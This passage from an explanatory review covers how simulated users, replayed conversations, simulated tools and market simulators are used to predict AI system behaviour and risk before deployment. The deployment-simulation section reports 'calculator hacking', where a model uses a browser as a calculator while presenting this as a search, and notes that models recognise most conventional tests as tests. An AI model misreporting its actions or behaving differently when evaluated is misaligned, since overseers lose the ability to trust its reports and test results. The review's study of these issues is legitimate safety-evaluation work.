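Pohl and colleagues then withheld the participants' first answers and had the models guess them from the rest of the persona. All six models got the distribution of first answers wrong and then showed a significant bias in the final views. When the models had the real first answers, removing demographics and personality from the persona had no consistent effect. Accuracy depended more on the first answer than on these other details.

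This makes long simulations a particular concern. In a simulated debate with many rounds, each round starts from the model's own previous answers. Pohl and colleagues infer that these answers drift away from real views even if the first round used real data, which they call "simulation drift". They tested only one round, so they did not measure the drift.

They also checked whether later training explains the bias towards neutral answers, as Li and colleagues' argument might imply. They compared versions of OLMo 3, a family of models whose developers published versions from each stage of training after the initial one. The later versions were neither consistently better nor worse at simulating people, so the cause of the bias remains open.

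### Simulated customers

Language models also play customers in tests of AI agents. In tau-bench, a widely used benchmark, a customer-service agent handles airline bookings and retail orders by talking to a simulated customer and using software tools. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the correct state.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people who played the same customer roles in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, completing up to 77.8%, so with the most lenient one it failed 39% less often than with people.

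The transcripts suggest why. About 29% of the human messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o playing a customer. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, while people were polite in 15% of theirs. Simulated customers tended to give names, order numbers and dates up front, whereas people waited for the agent to ask and complained more bluntly. A test without confused or angry customers leaves out the conversations where an agent is most likely to fail.

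Four models specially trained to imitate users erred in the other direction, and the agent did worse with them than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the role instructions, not to greater realism. If a developer averaged results from lenient and incompetent simulators, the errors could cancel and give a realistic success rate even though neither kind of simulator behaved like real users.

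Zhou and colleagues summarized the comparison with an index from 0 to 100 that combines conversational style, task outcomes and users' ratings. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. The index has a weakness for safety purposes: its behavioural part compares overall rates, so it can't distinguish a population in which everyone is polite in 15% of messages from one in which 15% of people are always polite and the rest never are.

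A simulator's wording can also be unrealistic when its outcomes are fairly realistic. GPT-4o scored 31.5 for communication style, against 87.4 among people. When Zhou and colleagues sorted tasks by difficulty and compared success rates, GPT-4o differed from the human results by 9.6 percentage points on average, close to the 8.1 points between groups of people. The second comparison matters more for a claim about success rates.

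Instructing a simulator to act more like a person is not a simple remedy. When the researchers wrote their findings into a prompt for GPT-5 mini, some of the model's habits became more human, but its index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

People judged that the agent had succeeded in 71% of the conversations that the automatic check marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those marked as successes. Even a perfect simulated customer would not correct these errors, because they come from how the benchmark defines success.

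*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri and colleagues, 2026) is a second comparison on tau-bench. It covers only the retail tasks but examines differences between demographic groups, and the rest of its title describes simulated users as "unreliable proxies for human users". The two studies complement each other because an overall success rate doesn't show whose requests fail. Zhou and colleagues recruited mostly English speakers in the United States and recommend testing whether results hold for other users.

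### Evidence in favour of simulated people

Other studies report better results. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) built twins of over 1,000 people from interview transcripts. The twins predicted people's answers to a large US social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers when asked again.

A relative accuracy should be compared with that of a simple method. In the mega-study, the same calculation gives 0.748 ÷ 0.817 = 92% for the full twins, but also 90% for a prompt with no personal information and 77% for random answers. The two studies used different questions, so we can't conclude from these figures that interviews add little.

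Park and colleagues also reported a higher correlation than the mega-study, but Peng and colleagues point out that Park's team calculated it across questions for each person instead of across people for each question. The choice matters because some statements are more popular than others, so a simulator that gave everyone the population's average answer could still correlate strongly with each person's answers across questions. It would have no correlation across people, because its answer to each question would never vary.

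Simulated people have also reproduced the direction of many experimental effects. Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) repeated published psychology and management experiments with language models and recovered up to 81% of the main effects. They also found many false positives, where the models showed an effect that people had not. Pohl and colleagues reported that the simulated effects were consistently larger than the human ones. In *Twin-2K-500*, digital twins reproduced only about half of the effects tested. Such simulations can help researchers decide which experiments to run on people, but they are weak evidence that a harm is absent or has a particular size.

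A broader defence is that some questions about groups can be answered without simulating individuals accurately. Wu, Peng and colleagues cite Schelling's model of segregation, in which simple, identical preferences for similar neighbours can divide a city. They accept that a simulation with too little variety can still answer questions about central tendencies, or about whether a stable outcome exists. If a company only needs the average number of support requests per day, correct average behaviour may be enough. Researchers can also use a smaller number of human answers to correct the simulated average, an approach that *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) tests on digital twins.

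Granovetter's threshold model of collective behaviour, which Wu, Peng and colleagues also cite, shows how easily this defence fails. The model assumes that each person joins a protest once a certain number of others, their threshold, have joined. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 join. If the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, only the first person protests, even though the average threshold has changed by just 0.01. If everyone had the average threshold, nobody would protest.

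In a review of 21 simulation studies, Wu, Peng and colleagues found that most compared their results with real data, but fewer than half explicitly assessed variety. Most of those that did found less variety than among real people.

### Experiments on real people

Google DeepMind tested manipulation by AI more directly, on 10,101 real people. Real participants already differ in the hidden causes of their behavior, so researchers don't have to list those causes in advance or guess how common they are. If one person in 1,000 were unusually easy to manipulate, a representative sample of that size would include about ten such people.

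However, ten people would have almost no effect on the average, and researchers would struggle to identify them afterwards unless they had measured what makes them vulnerable. Recruitment can also miss the people most at risk. Peng and colleagues note that ethical limits rule out many harmful experiments and make some rare groups difficult to study, which is one reason researchers turn to simulation.

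### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation uses real users' words and generates only the chatbot's reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

- They draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an existing model, after removing identifying information.
- They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
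- The new model writes the next reply.
- Another language model checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit searches for new kinds.
- The share of bad replies becomes the forecast, which OpenAI can compare with the real share after release.

Replaying real conversations avoids most of the faults of simulated people, because the conversations already include impatient, confused and isolated users in their real proportions. It also makes tests harder for the model to recognize. When GPT-5.2 classified conversations, it labelled 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones. It labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional safety and ability tests as tests.

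Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 and preregistered three hypotheses. They froze the forecasts before looking at the real rates, but the forecasts used a method updated after the model's release.

The first hypothesis was that the simulation would predict better than assuming no change from the previous model. The data did not support this (p = 0.66), although the simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories. The second was that it would beat forecasts based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. It did so in 6 of the 9 categories that could be compared, and the overall difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.047). The third was that no new kind of misalignment would appear at a rate above about 0.003%, and the audit found none.

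Results look better for misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half. The simulation beat the no-change assumption in 8 of 11 such categories. Across several releases, it correctly predicted the direction of these larger changes in 12 of 13 cases that allowed a comparison, while the difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13. These larger changes matter most, but a developer can't identify them until after release. An assumption of no change is also bound to do badly when researchers select the cases where something changed.

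The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, for example, the forecast might be 15 or 6.7. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test software and the real product. Williams and colleagues showed this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 itself, so any remaining difference had to come from the software. Without these software differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

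OpenAI does not expect the method to measure misbehaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

Researchers outside the company can apply the method to WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error across several releases was a factor of 2.4 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data.

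### Agents that use tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder, because its next step depends on what its software tools return. Running a new model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools for 120,000 internal coding sessions. The simulating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only connections to other services.

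To check realism, the study showed a third model a real and a simulated continuation side by side and asked it to pick the real one. The model chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help and 49.5% of the time when it had all the extra help, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

That result is strong evidence that individual sessions look real, but it is weak evidence about rare events. Suppose a simulator reproduces everything perfectly except for an unusual tool failure that occurs in 1% of real sessions. A perfect judge would recognize the real session in that 1% and have to guess in the other 99%, so it would still mistake the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time. This omission would be serious because, as Williams and colleagues note, unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave.

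### Reactions and harmed groups

Deployment simulation generates one reply and stops. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. But those forecasts concern the share of bad replies, whereas some harm develops in the user over many conversations. Isolated users could gradually come to rely on the emotional-support chatbot even if each reply passed the check. The replayed conversations also reflect how users responded to the old model, so they can't show whether the new one would make people more dependent. To find out, a developer would have to simulate the users' reactions, with the problems that brings, or follow real users over time.

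An overall rate can also hide harm concentrated in one group. Suppose the old model gives 20 bad replies per 100,000 to every group of users. The new model gives 10 per 100,000 overall, but all of them go to a group that sends 5% of the messages. The overall rate has halved, but the rate for that group has risen tenfold, to 200 per 100,000.

Measuring rates separately for each language, topic or type of request can reveal such a group, unless a hidden cause defines it. Removing account identifiers protects users' privacy but makes it harder to tell whether ten bad replies went to ten people or to one person.

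## Simulated markets and agents with shared causes

The same number of failures can be spread over many days or happen all at once. Suppose that 1,000 trading agents each sell their shares on 10% of days. If they decide independently, about 100 sell on a typical day, with a standard deviation of 9.5. If they all follow one signal that the simulator doesn't observe, the average is still 100 sellers a day, but no day has 100 sellers, because all 1,000 sell on 10% of days and none sell on the rest.

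Each agent's own record looks the same in both cases, so a simulator can be perfectly calibrated for every agent and still mispredict the market. If the market has buyers for at most 200 sellers, independent agents will practically never exceed that limit, because it is more than ten standard deviations above the average number of sellers, but agents that share the signal will exceed it on one day in ten.

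Most real cases are somewhere in between. If n agents each sell with probability p, and the decisions of any two have a correlation of ρ, then:

variance of the number of sellers = n × p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

| Correlation between two agents | Standard deviation of the number of sellers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 |
| 0.01 | 31 |
| 0.1 | 95 |
| 1 | 300 |

A correlation of 0.01 is hard to see in any one pair of agents, because both sell on 1.09% of days instead of 1%. But it more than triples the standard deviation of the total number that sell. Adding agents doesn't remove this risk. At a correlation of 0.1, the share of agents that sell has a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points, whether there are a thousand agents or a million.

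Developers can look for dependence between agents that share a signal by comparing simulated daily totals with real ones, or by using scores for joint distributions. Either check works only if the signal occurred during the test period. Observing a thousand agents for one day gives only one observation of a signal they all share.

### Copies of one AI model

Copies of an AI model have the same weights, so they have the same flaws. They can still answer the same question differently, but they draw their answers from the same probabilities.

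Whether copies of a model fail at the same time depends on what triggers their shared flaw. Suppose the model misreads dates in an unusual format. If that format appears occasionally in individual customers' files, the failures are scattered. If a supplier of market data switches to it overnight, every copy that uses the data fails the next morning. A 1% failure rate in a test is compatible with either pattern.

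Shared flaws also weaken backups. Suppose three copies vote on each decision and each is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about 0.03% of cases. But if they always make the same errors, the majority is still wrong in 1% of cases, so the two extra copies don't help. A copy that checks another copy's work has the same weakness.

Testing more copies on the same inputs adds little evidence because their results are correlated. If the correlation between any two copies is 0.1, the average result of 1,000 copies is about as informative as that of ten independent systems. Varying the inputs is more useful, because it can reveal which conditions make all the copies fail.

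### How feedback separates outcomes

Traders can also fail together without a common signal or flaw, because each one's sales change the price for everyone else. Suppose many investment funds each hold £100 of shares, funded with £88 of borrowed money and £12 of their own. Their lenders require each fund's own money to be at least 10% of the value of its shares.

- If share prices fall by 2%, each fund has £98 of shares and £10 of its own money, or 10.2%. Nobody has to sell.
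- If prices fall by 3%, each fund has £97 of shares and only £9 of its own money, so it must sell £7 of shares to get down to £90.
- If every £1 that each fund sells lowers the price by 0.2%, these sales lower it by another 1.4%. Each fund loses a further £1.26 and has to sell another £11.34.
- The sales continue until prices are about 16% below where they started.

The tipping point is an initial fall of about 2.2%. Smaller falls go no further, while larger ones grow to about 15% or more, so the final fall is never between these two values. If the initial price changes follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.5%, about 7% of them cross the tipping point. The mean outcome is a fall of about 0.9%, which looks like an ordinary day. A simulator trained only on prices doesn't observe how much the funds have borrowed, so the debt is a hidden cause.

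Economists call the lenders' rule an occasionally binding constraint, because it has no effect until the funds reach the limit. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2019), in *Multimodality in Macro-Financial Dynamics*, argue that such constraints on banks and other financial firms can cause forecasts for a whole economy to have several peaks. They base this on existing models and do not solve a new one.

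Another version of the paper, by Boyarchenko, Adrian and Giannone (2020), describes these models in more detail. In one, financial firms face a limit on their equity capital, and the extra return that investors demand for taking risks rises when the limit binds. In another, the limit applies to value at risk, a measure of how much a firm could lose in bad conditions. Some of the models assume normally distributed shocks, so the extreme outcomes come from how the economy amplifies those shocks.

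Several peaks therefore don't prove that an economy has several stable states. In the funds example, each initial fall leads to exactly one outcome, and amplification alone separates the crashes from the ordinary days.

### Growth forecasts with several peaks

Adrian and colleagues looked for this pattern in US data from 1973 to 2019. They estimated the joint distribution of the next quarter's economic growth and a financial conditions index that combines 105 measures of financial activity. Their method places a bump of probability on each past quarter, as modal regression does, and gives the most weight to quarters that followed similar conditions.

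In ordinary times, the forecasts had one peak and were close to a normal distribution. Additional peaks appeared when financial conditions tightened sharply: in the early 1980s, around the 1987 stock market crash, during the 1998 crisis at the hedge fund LTCM, and from late 2007. In the third quarter of 2008, the forecast for the next quarter had a smaller peak at near-zero growth and average financial conditions, and a larger one at negative growth and tight conditions. The mean of such a forecast is worse than the good outcome and milder than the bad one.

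A linear model did not produce the additional peaks, even when its shocks could follow any distribution. Adrian and colleagues conclude that the peaks come from amplification, not from unusual shocks. This supports the theory of financial constraints, but other forms of amplification could produce the same pattern.

The result was weaker for forecasts of the 2008 crisis that used only earlier data. The separate peaks emerged a quarter later, and the forecasts did not predict how tight financial conditions would become. The method could predict two outcomes only because the earlier data included some tight periods that led to deep downturns and others that passed with little damage. At the height of the crisis, its one-quarter-ahead forecasts had worse log scores than the linear models' forecasts because it gave too little probability to what happened.

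### The reanalysis

Mitchell, Poon and Zhu (2023), in *Constructing Density Forecasts from Quantile Regressions*, found several peaks with a different method. They started from an influential study by Adrian and colleagues, which had predicted four quantiles of growth, such as the value below which growth falls 5% of the time. That study then fitted a smooth curve through the quantiles, but this type of curve can have only one peak.

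Mitchell and colleagues kept the same data and predictors but used 19 quantiles and spread the probability evenly between each neighbouring pair. The forecast distributions then had several peaks around recessions, including in 2008. Using more quantiles with the original single-peaked curve made little difference, so the curve's assumed shape had hidden the other peaks.

They also tested both methods on artificial data from a known distribution with two peaks. They compared each forecast with the true distribution using a standard measure of difference that is zero for a perfect match. With 100 observations, the difference was 0.30 for the single-peaked curve and 0.03 for the flexible method. The flexible method rarely produced false peaks unless the sample was very small.

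These checks show that the method can find two peaks when they exist, but they don't confirm the peaks in the growth forecasts. Each quarter has only one real outcome, and Mitchell and colleagues found weaker evidence of several peaks when they used only earlier data. Forecasts with better predictors looked more symmetric in recessions, although some evidence of several peaks remained. Part of the original pattern may therefore have appeared because the simpler model lacked information.

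The flexible forecasts had slightly better average scores in some comparisons, but the differences were not statistically significant. Mitchell and colleagues explain that periods with several peaks are rare and short, so they hardly affect an average over decades. A developer who chose a market simulator by its average score would have little reason to prefer one that includes crises.

### How little the data reveal beyond the mean

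Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020), in *When is Growth at Risk?*, are much more pessimistic. Using data from the United States and 12 other advanced economies, they could estimate only the mean of future growth with reasonable precision. Their estimates of its spread, asymmetry and tendency to extremes were too uncertain to be useful. None of their models predicted the 2008 recession in advance, and financial data added very little information beyond that in other economic data.

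Small changes in the data could alter the shape of the distribution. With US data from 1975, the model could not distinguish between low average growth with occasional booms and high average growth with occasional slumps. Leaving out the late 1970s eliminated the first possibility.

Their statistical model assumes a single peak, so its results can't rule out a second one, but they do make it hard to defend any precise probability for a crisis. Adrian and colleagues found additional peaks in four periods, two of which coincided with deep recessions, in the early 1980s and from late 2007. Even if all four periods were independent repetitions of the same situation, two bad outcomes out of four would be compatible with any probability from about 7% to 93%.

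Adding data from more countries helps less than the number of countries suggests. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues count only two US banking crises since 1980, but 99 country-years of banking crisis across all 13 countries between 1980 and 2016. Many of those country-years belong to the same global crisis, so they amount to far fewer than 99 independent observations.

Market simulators have the same problem on a larger scale. A company may train one on billions of trades and still have data from only two or three crashes. Those crashes are enough evidence that a safety test should include a crisis, but too few to estimate how often one will occur. Financial stress tests avoid this difficulty by starting from a specified crisis and estimating its effects.

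### Learned market simulators

An exchange's order book lists all open offers to buy and sell. An order-book generator learns from records of new orders, cancellations and trades. It predicts a probability for each possible next event, samples an event, updates the book and repeats, much as an autoregressive traffic simulator does with movements. The program under test can add its own orders, and the generator continues from the changed book.

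Developers can check such a generator by comparing simulated and real distributions of price changes, trading volumes and the gap between the best offers to buy and sell. They can also check for known patterns, such as turbulent periods clustering together. But a generator that passes these tests for each share can still fail to simulate many shares falling together. If its training data contain only ordinary months, it will probably omit crashes, and testing it on other ordinary months won't reveal the omission.

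Dumitrescu, Peignon and Thomas (2026), in *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series*, deal with price bubbles, in which a price either keeps rising or collapses. In a simple case of the processes they study, a bubble has a 90% chance of surviving each period and grows by about 11% if it does. After ten periods, there is a 35% chance that the price has almost tripled and a 65% chance that it has collapsed. The mean forecast is that the price stays the same, which matches neither outcome.

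Dumitrescu and colleagues forecast with a mixture density network, like Bishop's, but its ten curves can be lopsided and give more probability to extremes than normal curves do. Extreme prices are rare in the training data, so the team gives them more weight. If 1% of observations are extreme, each counts about 100 times as much as an ordinary one. This makes the network predict extremes too often, so the team corrects its probabilities afterwards using separate data with the original proportion of extremes.

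The network was tested mainly on artificial series of 5,000 observations, for which the correct answers can be calculated, and also on natural gas prices. It performed better than the existing methods it was compared with. But the artificial data follow rules that produce bubbles repeatedly, whereas a real market may provide only a few. The network also forecasts a price without simulating how other traders respond, so it can't be used to test how a trading program would affect the market.

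### Language-model traders

Language models can play the other traders, and researchers can compare the resulting markets with laboratory markets of people. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had 20 copies of the same model trade a share over 30 rounds. The share's payments made it worth 14 units throughout, and the traders could calculate this value. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ran 19 markets with people under nearly the same conditions.

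Prices among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically differed from the true value by about 0.7 units. For GPT-3.5, the least accurate model, the difference was about 5 units, compared with about 21 for the average price in the human markets. Some models produced small bubbles, but none came close to the human ones. The human figure may be too low because it comes from the average of many price paths, and if bubbles peak in different rounds, their average is flatter than the individual bubbles.

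Henning and colleagues also found that the models' final wealth varied less than people's. They interpret this as less variety in strategy, which is plausible. But when prices stay near the true value, nobody can gain or lose much by trading, so wealth would vary less even if strategies differed. Wu, Peng and colleagues point out that agents who behave alike often settle into a state that researchers could have calculated without a simulation. A market of such agents is a poor test of what happens when traders disagree.

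Newer models do produce large bubbles in an experiment with stronger feedback. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, had six agents forecast a share price for 50 periods and rewarded them for accuracy. The forecasts determined the price:

price now = (average forecast for the next period + 3) ÷ 1.05

If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also the share's true value. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so optimistic forecasts are largely self-fulfilling. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods.

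| Traders | Markets with a bubble |
|---|---|
| People | 83% (5 of 6) |
| Copies of o3, o3-mini, OLMO-Think or Qwen3-14B | 100% |
| Copies of Qwen3-32B | 40% |
| Copies of any of ten other models | 0% |
| One copy each of six different models | 52% |

With one exception, markets whose traders were all copies of the same model either always had bubbles or never did. The choice of model can therefore act as a shared cause. If a developer doesn't know which model most traders will use, an average bubble rate across models may describe none of the markets that could occur. A single setting can have the same effect, since Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles when Saxena and colleagues switched off its reasoning. However, some of the results with no bubbles come from only six markets, which is compatible with a true bubble rate as high as 39%.

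The mixed markets were much less predictable. All 50 runs used the same six models and instructions, but about half had a bubble. Only two of the six models produce bubbles when they trade only with copies of themselves. In 12% of the runs, the market was fairly calm for 25 periods and then became turbulent. A test that stopped halfway would have classed these markets as stable. Henning and colleagues had also mixed six models and saw a bubble in one of three markets, but that result is compatible with any bubble rate from about 1% to 91%.

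Saxena and colleagues also measured how far the agents' errors coincided:

average squared error = spread of the forecasts around their average + squared error of that average

Adding more agents of the same kind can cancel out the first part but not the second, because the second consists of errors the agents share. In the mixed markets, the shared part made up 41% of the total, even though every agent was a different model.

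None of the models reproduced human bubbles closely. Qwen3-14B was fairly close to people in how often bubbles formed and how high prices rose. But its bubbles took about 7 periods to peak, compared with 16 for people, and about 9 periods to lose half their height, compared with 3. A trading program tested against these agents would have more time to escape a crash than it would among people.

The results also depended on the other traders. Among copies of itself, Gemini 3 Flash always forecast exactly 60, and the price never moved. When Saxena and colleagues placed one copy among five copies of Qwen3-14B, it soon abandoned that forecast, predicted what the others would do and followed the rising price. It earned more than they did, and the bubbles became shorter and sharper. GPT-5 Mini also began to follow the trend, but it dampened the price swings and earned less. A developer who tested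 each model only among its own copies would have judged both stable and missed that Gemini 3 Flash makes bubbles worse.

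## Testing a simulator on actions absent from its data

Developers usually test a new system because it will act differently from the people or software in the simulator's training data. The simulator then has to predict what follows an action that nobody took in that situation, or that people took for reasons the data don't record.

### Braking on ice

Suppose half the roads in a region are icy. Human drivers can see the ice, so they brake hard on dry roads and gently on icy ones. A simulator learns from records of their speed, position and braking, but it has no data on the road surface. The table gives the stopping distances.

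| | Dry road | Icy road | Simulator's prediction | True average over all roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | 20 m | 80 m | 20 m | 50 m |
| Gentle braking | 40 m | 60 m | 60 m | 50 m |

The training data contains only hard braking on dry roads and gentle braking on icy ones. The simulator's predictions match every recorded stop exactly, so it would get a perfect result even under a strictly proper scoring rule.

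A new driving system can't detect ice either, and it brakes hard on every road. With an obstacle 70 metres ahead, it stops in time in every simulated test but crashes on half of the real roads. Gentle braking would have avoided all the crashes, yet the simulator makes it look more dangerous. The true averages don't show which is safer, because they are the same for both ways of braking.

The new system's braking is an intervention, meaning an action set from outside, as opposed to one merely observed in past data. Statisticians write do(a) for setting the action to a. If x is what the model observes and h is a value of the hidden cause, the two predictions are:

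p(y | x, a) = sum over h of p(y | x, a, h) × p(h | x, a)

p(y | x, do(a)) = sum over h of p(y | x, a, h) × p(h | x)

Hard braking by a human driver and by a system that brakes hard everywhere produces mixtures of the same outcomes, with different weights. The road is certainly dry when the human brakes hard, but it is dry only half the time when the system does.

### When the two predictions agree

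Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, lists three conditions under which a prediction from observed actions is also correct for interventions:

- Consistency: the recorded outcome is the one that would have followed if someone had set the same action from outside.
- Conditional exchangeability: among cases that look the same to the model, the choice of action carries no information about what each action would lead to.
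- Positivity: the data include every action under consideration in every situation under consideration.

The icy-road example violates exchangeability because drivers brake hard only when the road is dry. *WhatIf* (2026) points out that a hidden cause violates exchangeability only if it influences the choice of action as well as the outcome. If human drivers couldn't see the ice, they would brake hard on both icy and dry roads. The records would then contain stops of 20 and 80 metres in equal numbers, and a simulator that keeps outcomes separate could learn both.

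The emotional-support chatbot may therefore be easier to simulate than the car. Suppose an earlier version of the chatbot chose its replies using only what users typed, and the simulator has the same text. Whether a user has other people to talk to strongly affects the outcome, but it could have influenced the replies only through that text, so exchangeability holds. Exchangeability would fail if the recorded replies came from human counsellors who could hear loneliness in a caller's voice. Positivity can fail in either case, because the new chatbot may give replies that are absent from the data.

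Yu proves that a violation of either exchangeability or positivity can make interventions unpredictable, since two different worlds can then produce identical records. Adding the road surface to the simulator's inputs would fix the violation of exchangeability but reveal a violation of positivity, because nobody in the data brakes hard on ice. The developer could then see which cases are missing and try hard braking on an icy test track. Yu also constructs an example in which no method that relies on records alone can always choose the better of two actions, but a method that also uses a single informative experiment can.

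The same error can occur in AI agents made of several components, according to *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026). For example, an agent might send its hardest tasks to a more capable model. If the records omit how hard each task was, a simulator can learn that using the more capable model causes failures.

### Simulators that ignore the action

When experts nearly always do the same thing in a given situation, a simulator can reproduce its data without using the action. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes how the simulator's prediction for any action can then approach the average result of experts' usual actions. For example, drivers almost always brake for a pedestrian in the road, so the simulator may learn that cars stop when a pedestrian is ahead. If the system under test accelerates instead, the simulated car may still stop, and the test records no collision.

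*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) measured how often this kind of error hides a crash. It used 100 dashcam scenes in which the filming car was about to collide with something. It gave each simulator the view from half a second before impact and the car's actual path. Vista produced a collision in 9% of the scenes, and another model, GEM, in 12%. In the scenes without a collision, the simulated car most often left the path it had been given, for example by slowing down or stopping. In others, the other vehicle kept pace, accelerated away or vanished.

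The researchers trace these omitted outcomes to training data in which dangerous situations almost always end safely. They trained a new model on both routine driving and real accident videos, and it produced a collision in 86% of the same scenes. A model that always predicts a crash would score 100% on this test, so they also tested the models on 50 uneventful clips from the same accident collection. The new model wrongly produced a collision in 8% of them, compared with 2% for each of the older models. It can distinguish dangerous scenes from ordinary ones. But crashes are far more common in its training data than on real roads, so the share of its rollouts that end in a crash isn't an estimate of real risk.

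The omission also affects which actions look safe. In six trials with a research van, a pedestrian dummy crossed the road, and the researchers used each simulator to choose between braking and driving on. Once the dummy had started to cross, the new model led to the right choice at all 30 decision points, and Vista at only 9. Before the dummy started to cross, Vista always led to the right choice, while the new model led to braking too early three times.

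Another remedy is to add data on actions that experts avoid. *ReSim* (2025) supplements real drives with simulated ones in which the car's steering and speed are chosen at random from a fixed set. Choosing at random covers unusual actions and prevents hidden causes from influencing the choice. But the simulated outcomes are only as accurate as the simulator that generated them.

### What recorded outcomes can refute

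Companies can't always run experiments to test a simulator. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) explains that even unlimited records of the kind they already have can't certify its predictions about interventions without further assumptions, such as that no hidden cause influenced people's actions. The paper proposes looking for predictions that the records can show to be false, whatever the hidden causes are.

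Their method builds on a known way to bound the average outcome of an action. For the cases in which people took the action, it uses the real outcomes. For all other cases, it assumes first the lowest possible outcome and then the highest:

lower bound = share who took the action × their average outcome + share who did not × lowest possible outcome

The upper bound uses the highest possible outcome instead. Drivers braked hard on half of the roads and always stopped within 70 metres. On the other half, hard braking might have worked every time or never. The true success rate is therefore between 50% and 100%. A simulator that predicts 40% must be wrong, but the one that predicts 100% passes even though the true rate is 50%. The gap between the bounds equals the share of cases in which people took a different action, so the method is weakest for actions people rarely take.

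Cornish and colleagues tested Pulse, a simulator of human physiology, using a version of these bounds that covers sequences of actions. Engineers built Pulse from known rules, but the method needs only a simulator's outputs, so it also works for learned simulators. The researchers compared Pulse with records of more than 11,000 intensive-care patients with sepsis, whose doctors may have chosen treatments for reasons that the records omit. They tested 1,442 hypotheses, each stating that Pulse's average for some measurement, group of patients and course of treatment satisfied one of the bounds. They rejected 24 of the 94 hypotheses about blood chloride, which Pulse consistently underestimated, and 21 of the 94 about sodium, which it overestimated.

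Comparing simulated averages directly with recorded ones could have misled a developer. In one example about blood bicarbonate, the two averages were closer in a case where the bounds refuted Pulse than in a case where the bounds did not. The recorded average covers only patients whom doctors chose to treat in a particular way, so it may not match what would happen if everyone received that treatment.

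### Programs that reproduce history

A simulator can also mishandle an input because that input never changed in the past. Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, studied simulation programs that language models write from a description of a process and its past records. Unlike learned simulators, these programs follow written rules, but developers often validate both by checking whether they reproduce history.

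One program that simulated loan applications ignored the recorded time each applicant spent on a form and always used one day. It still reproduced every recorded outcome, because every applicant in the records had spent exactly one day. When asked what would happen if an applicant finished the form in one second, the program predicted a time that was a full day too late. The error also affected other applications waiting for the same workers.

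The researchers built Vouch, a software library that decides whether to trust a program's answer to each what-if question. It works in four steps:

- A language model turns the question into a precisely specified change, and Vouch checks that the process allows it.
- Vouch runs the program without the change and requires it to reproduce the recorded outcomes exactly.
- It tests the same kind of change on other cases. For example, it adds an hour of work to another application, then checks that this application's outcome changes and that nothing earlier does.
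- It keeps a record of failed tests and rejects later answers that depend on the same kind of change.

None of these tests requires the right answer to the original question. The loan program fails because its output stays the same when another applicant takes an hour longer.

The main test used 62 programs written by two Claude models and covered manufacturing, computer operations, loans and a pharmacy. The table shows the results for 7,056 program-question pairs. The share trusted is below 100% even without extra checks because some programs gave no answer.

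| Check | Share of combinations with a trusted answer | Wrong answers trusted |
|---|---|---|
| No added check | 90.0% | 277 |
| Program reproduces history | 85.1% | 207 |
| Vouch | 80.1% | 5 |

Vouch still accepted 89% of the programs' answers, but it rejected 430 of the 6,075 correct answers, or about 7%.

Of the 277 wrong answers, 195 came from questions about changing the probability that a case takes one route or another through the process. These probabilities had never varied in the records, so the history check couldn't test the effect of changing them. In one example, all six loan programs from one software platform returned the recorded value of 47,253 seconds, but the correct answer was 207,014. Testing randomly chosen kinds of change hardly helped, leaving 205 wrong answers. Vouch did better because it tested the particular change in the question.

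Vouch was much less useful when the rules of a process changed. After the researchers added one worker to a team, every program failed to reproduce the new records, and Vouch accepted no answers, which was safe but unhelpful. Without further checks, 47% of the programs' answers were wrong. A simpler method accepted an answer only if a language model reached the same one by reading the document. It answered 47% of the questions and made no errors.

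The researchers also used Claude models to help write the reference simulator that supplied the correct answers. A misunderstanding shared by that simulator and the tested programs could therefore go unnoticed, although independent checks make this less likely.

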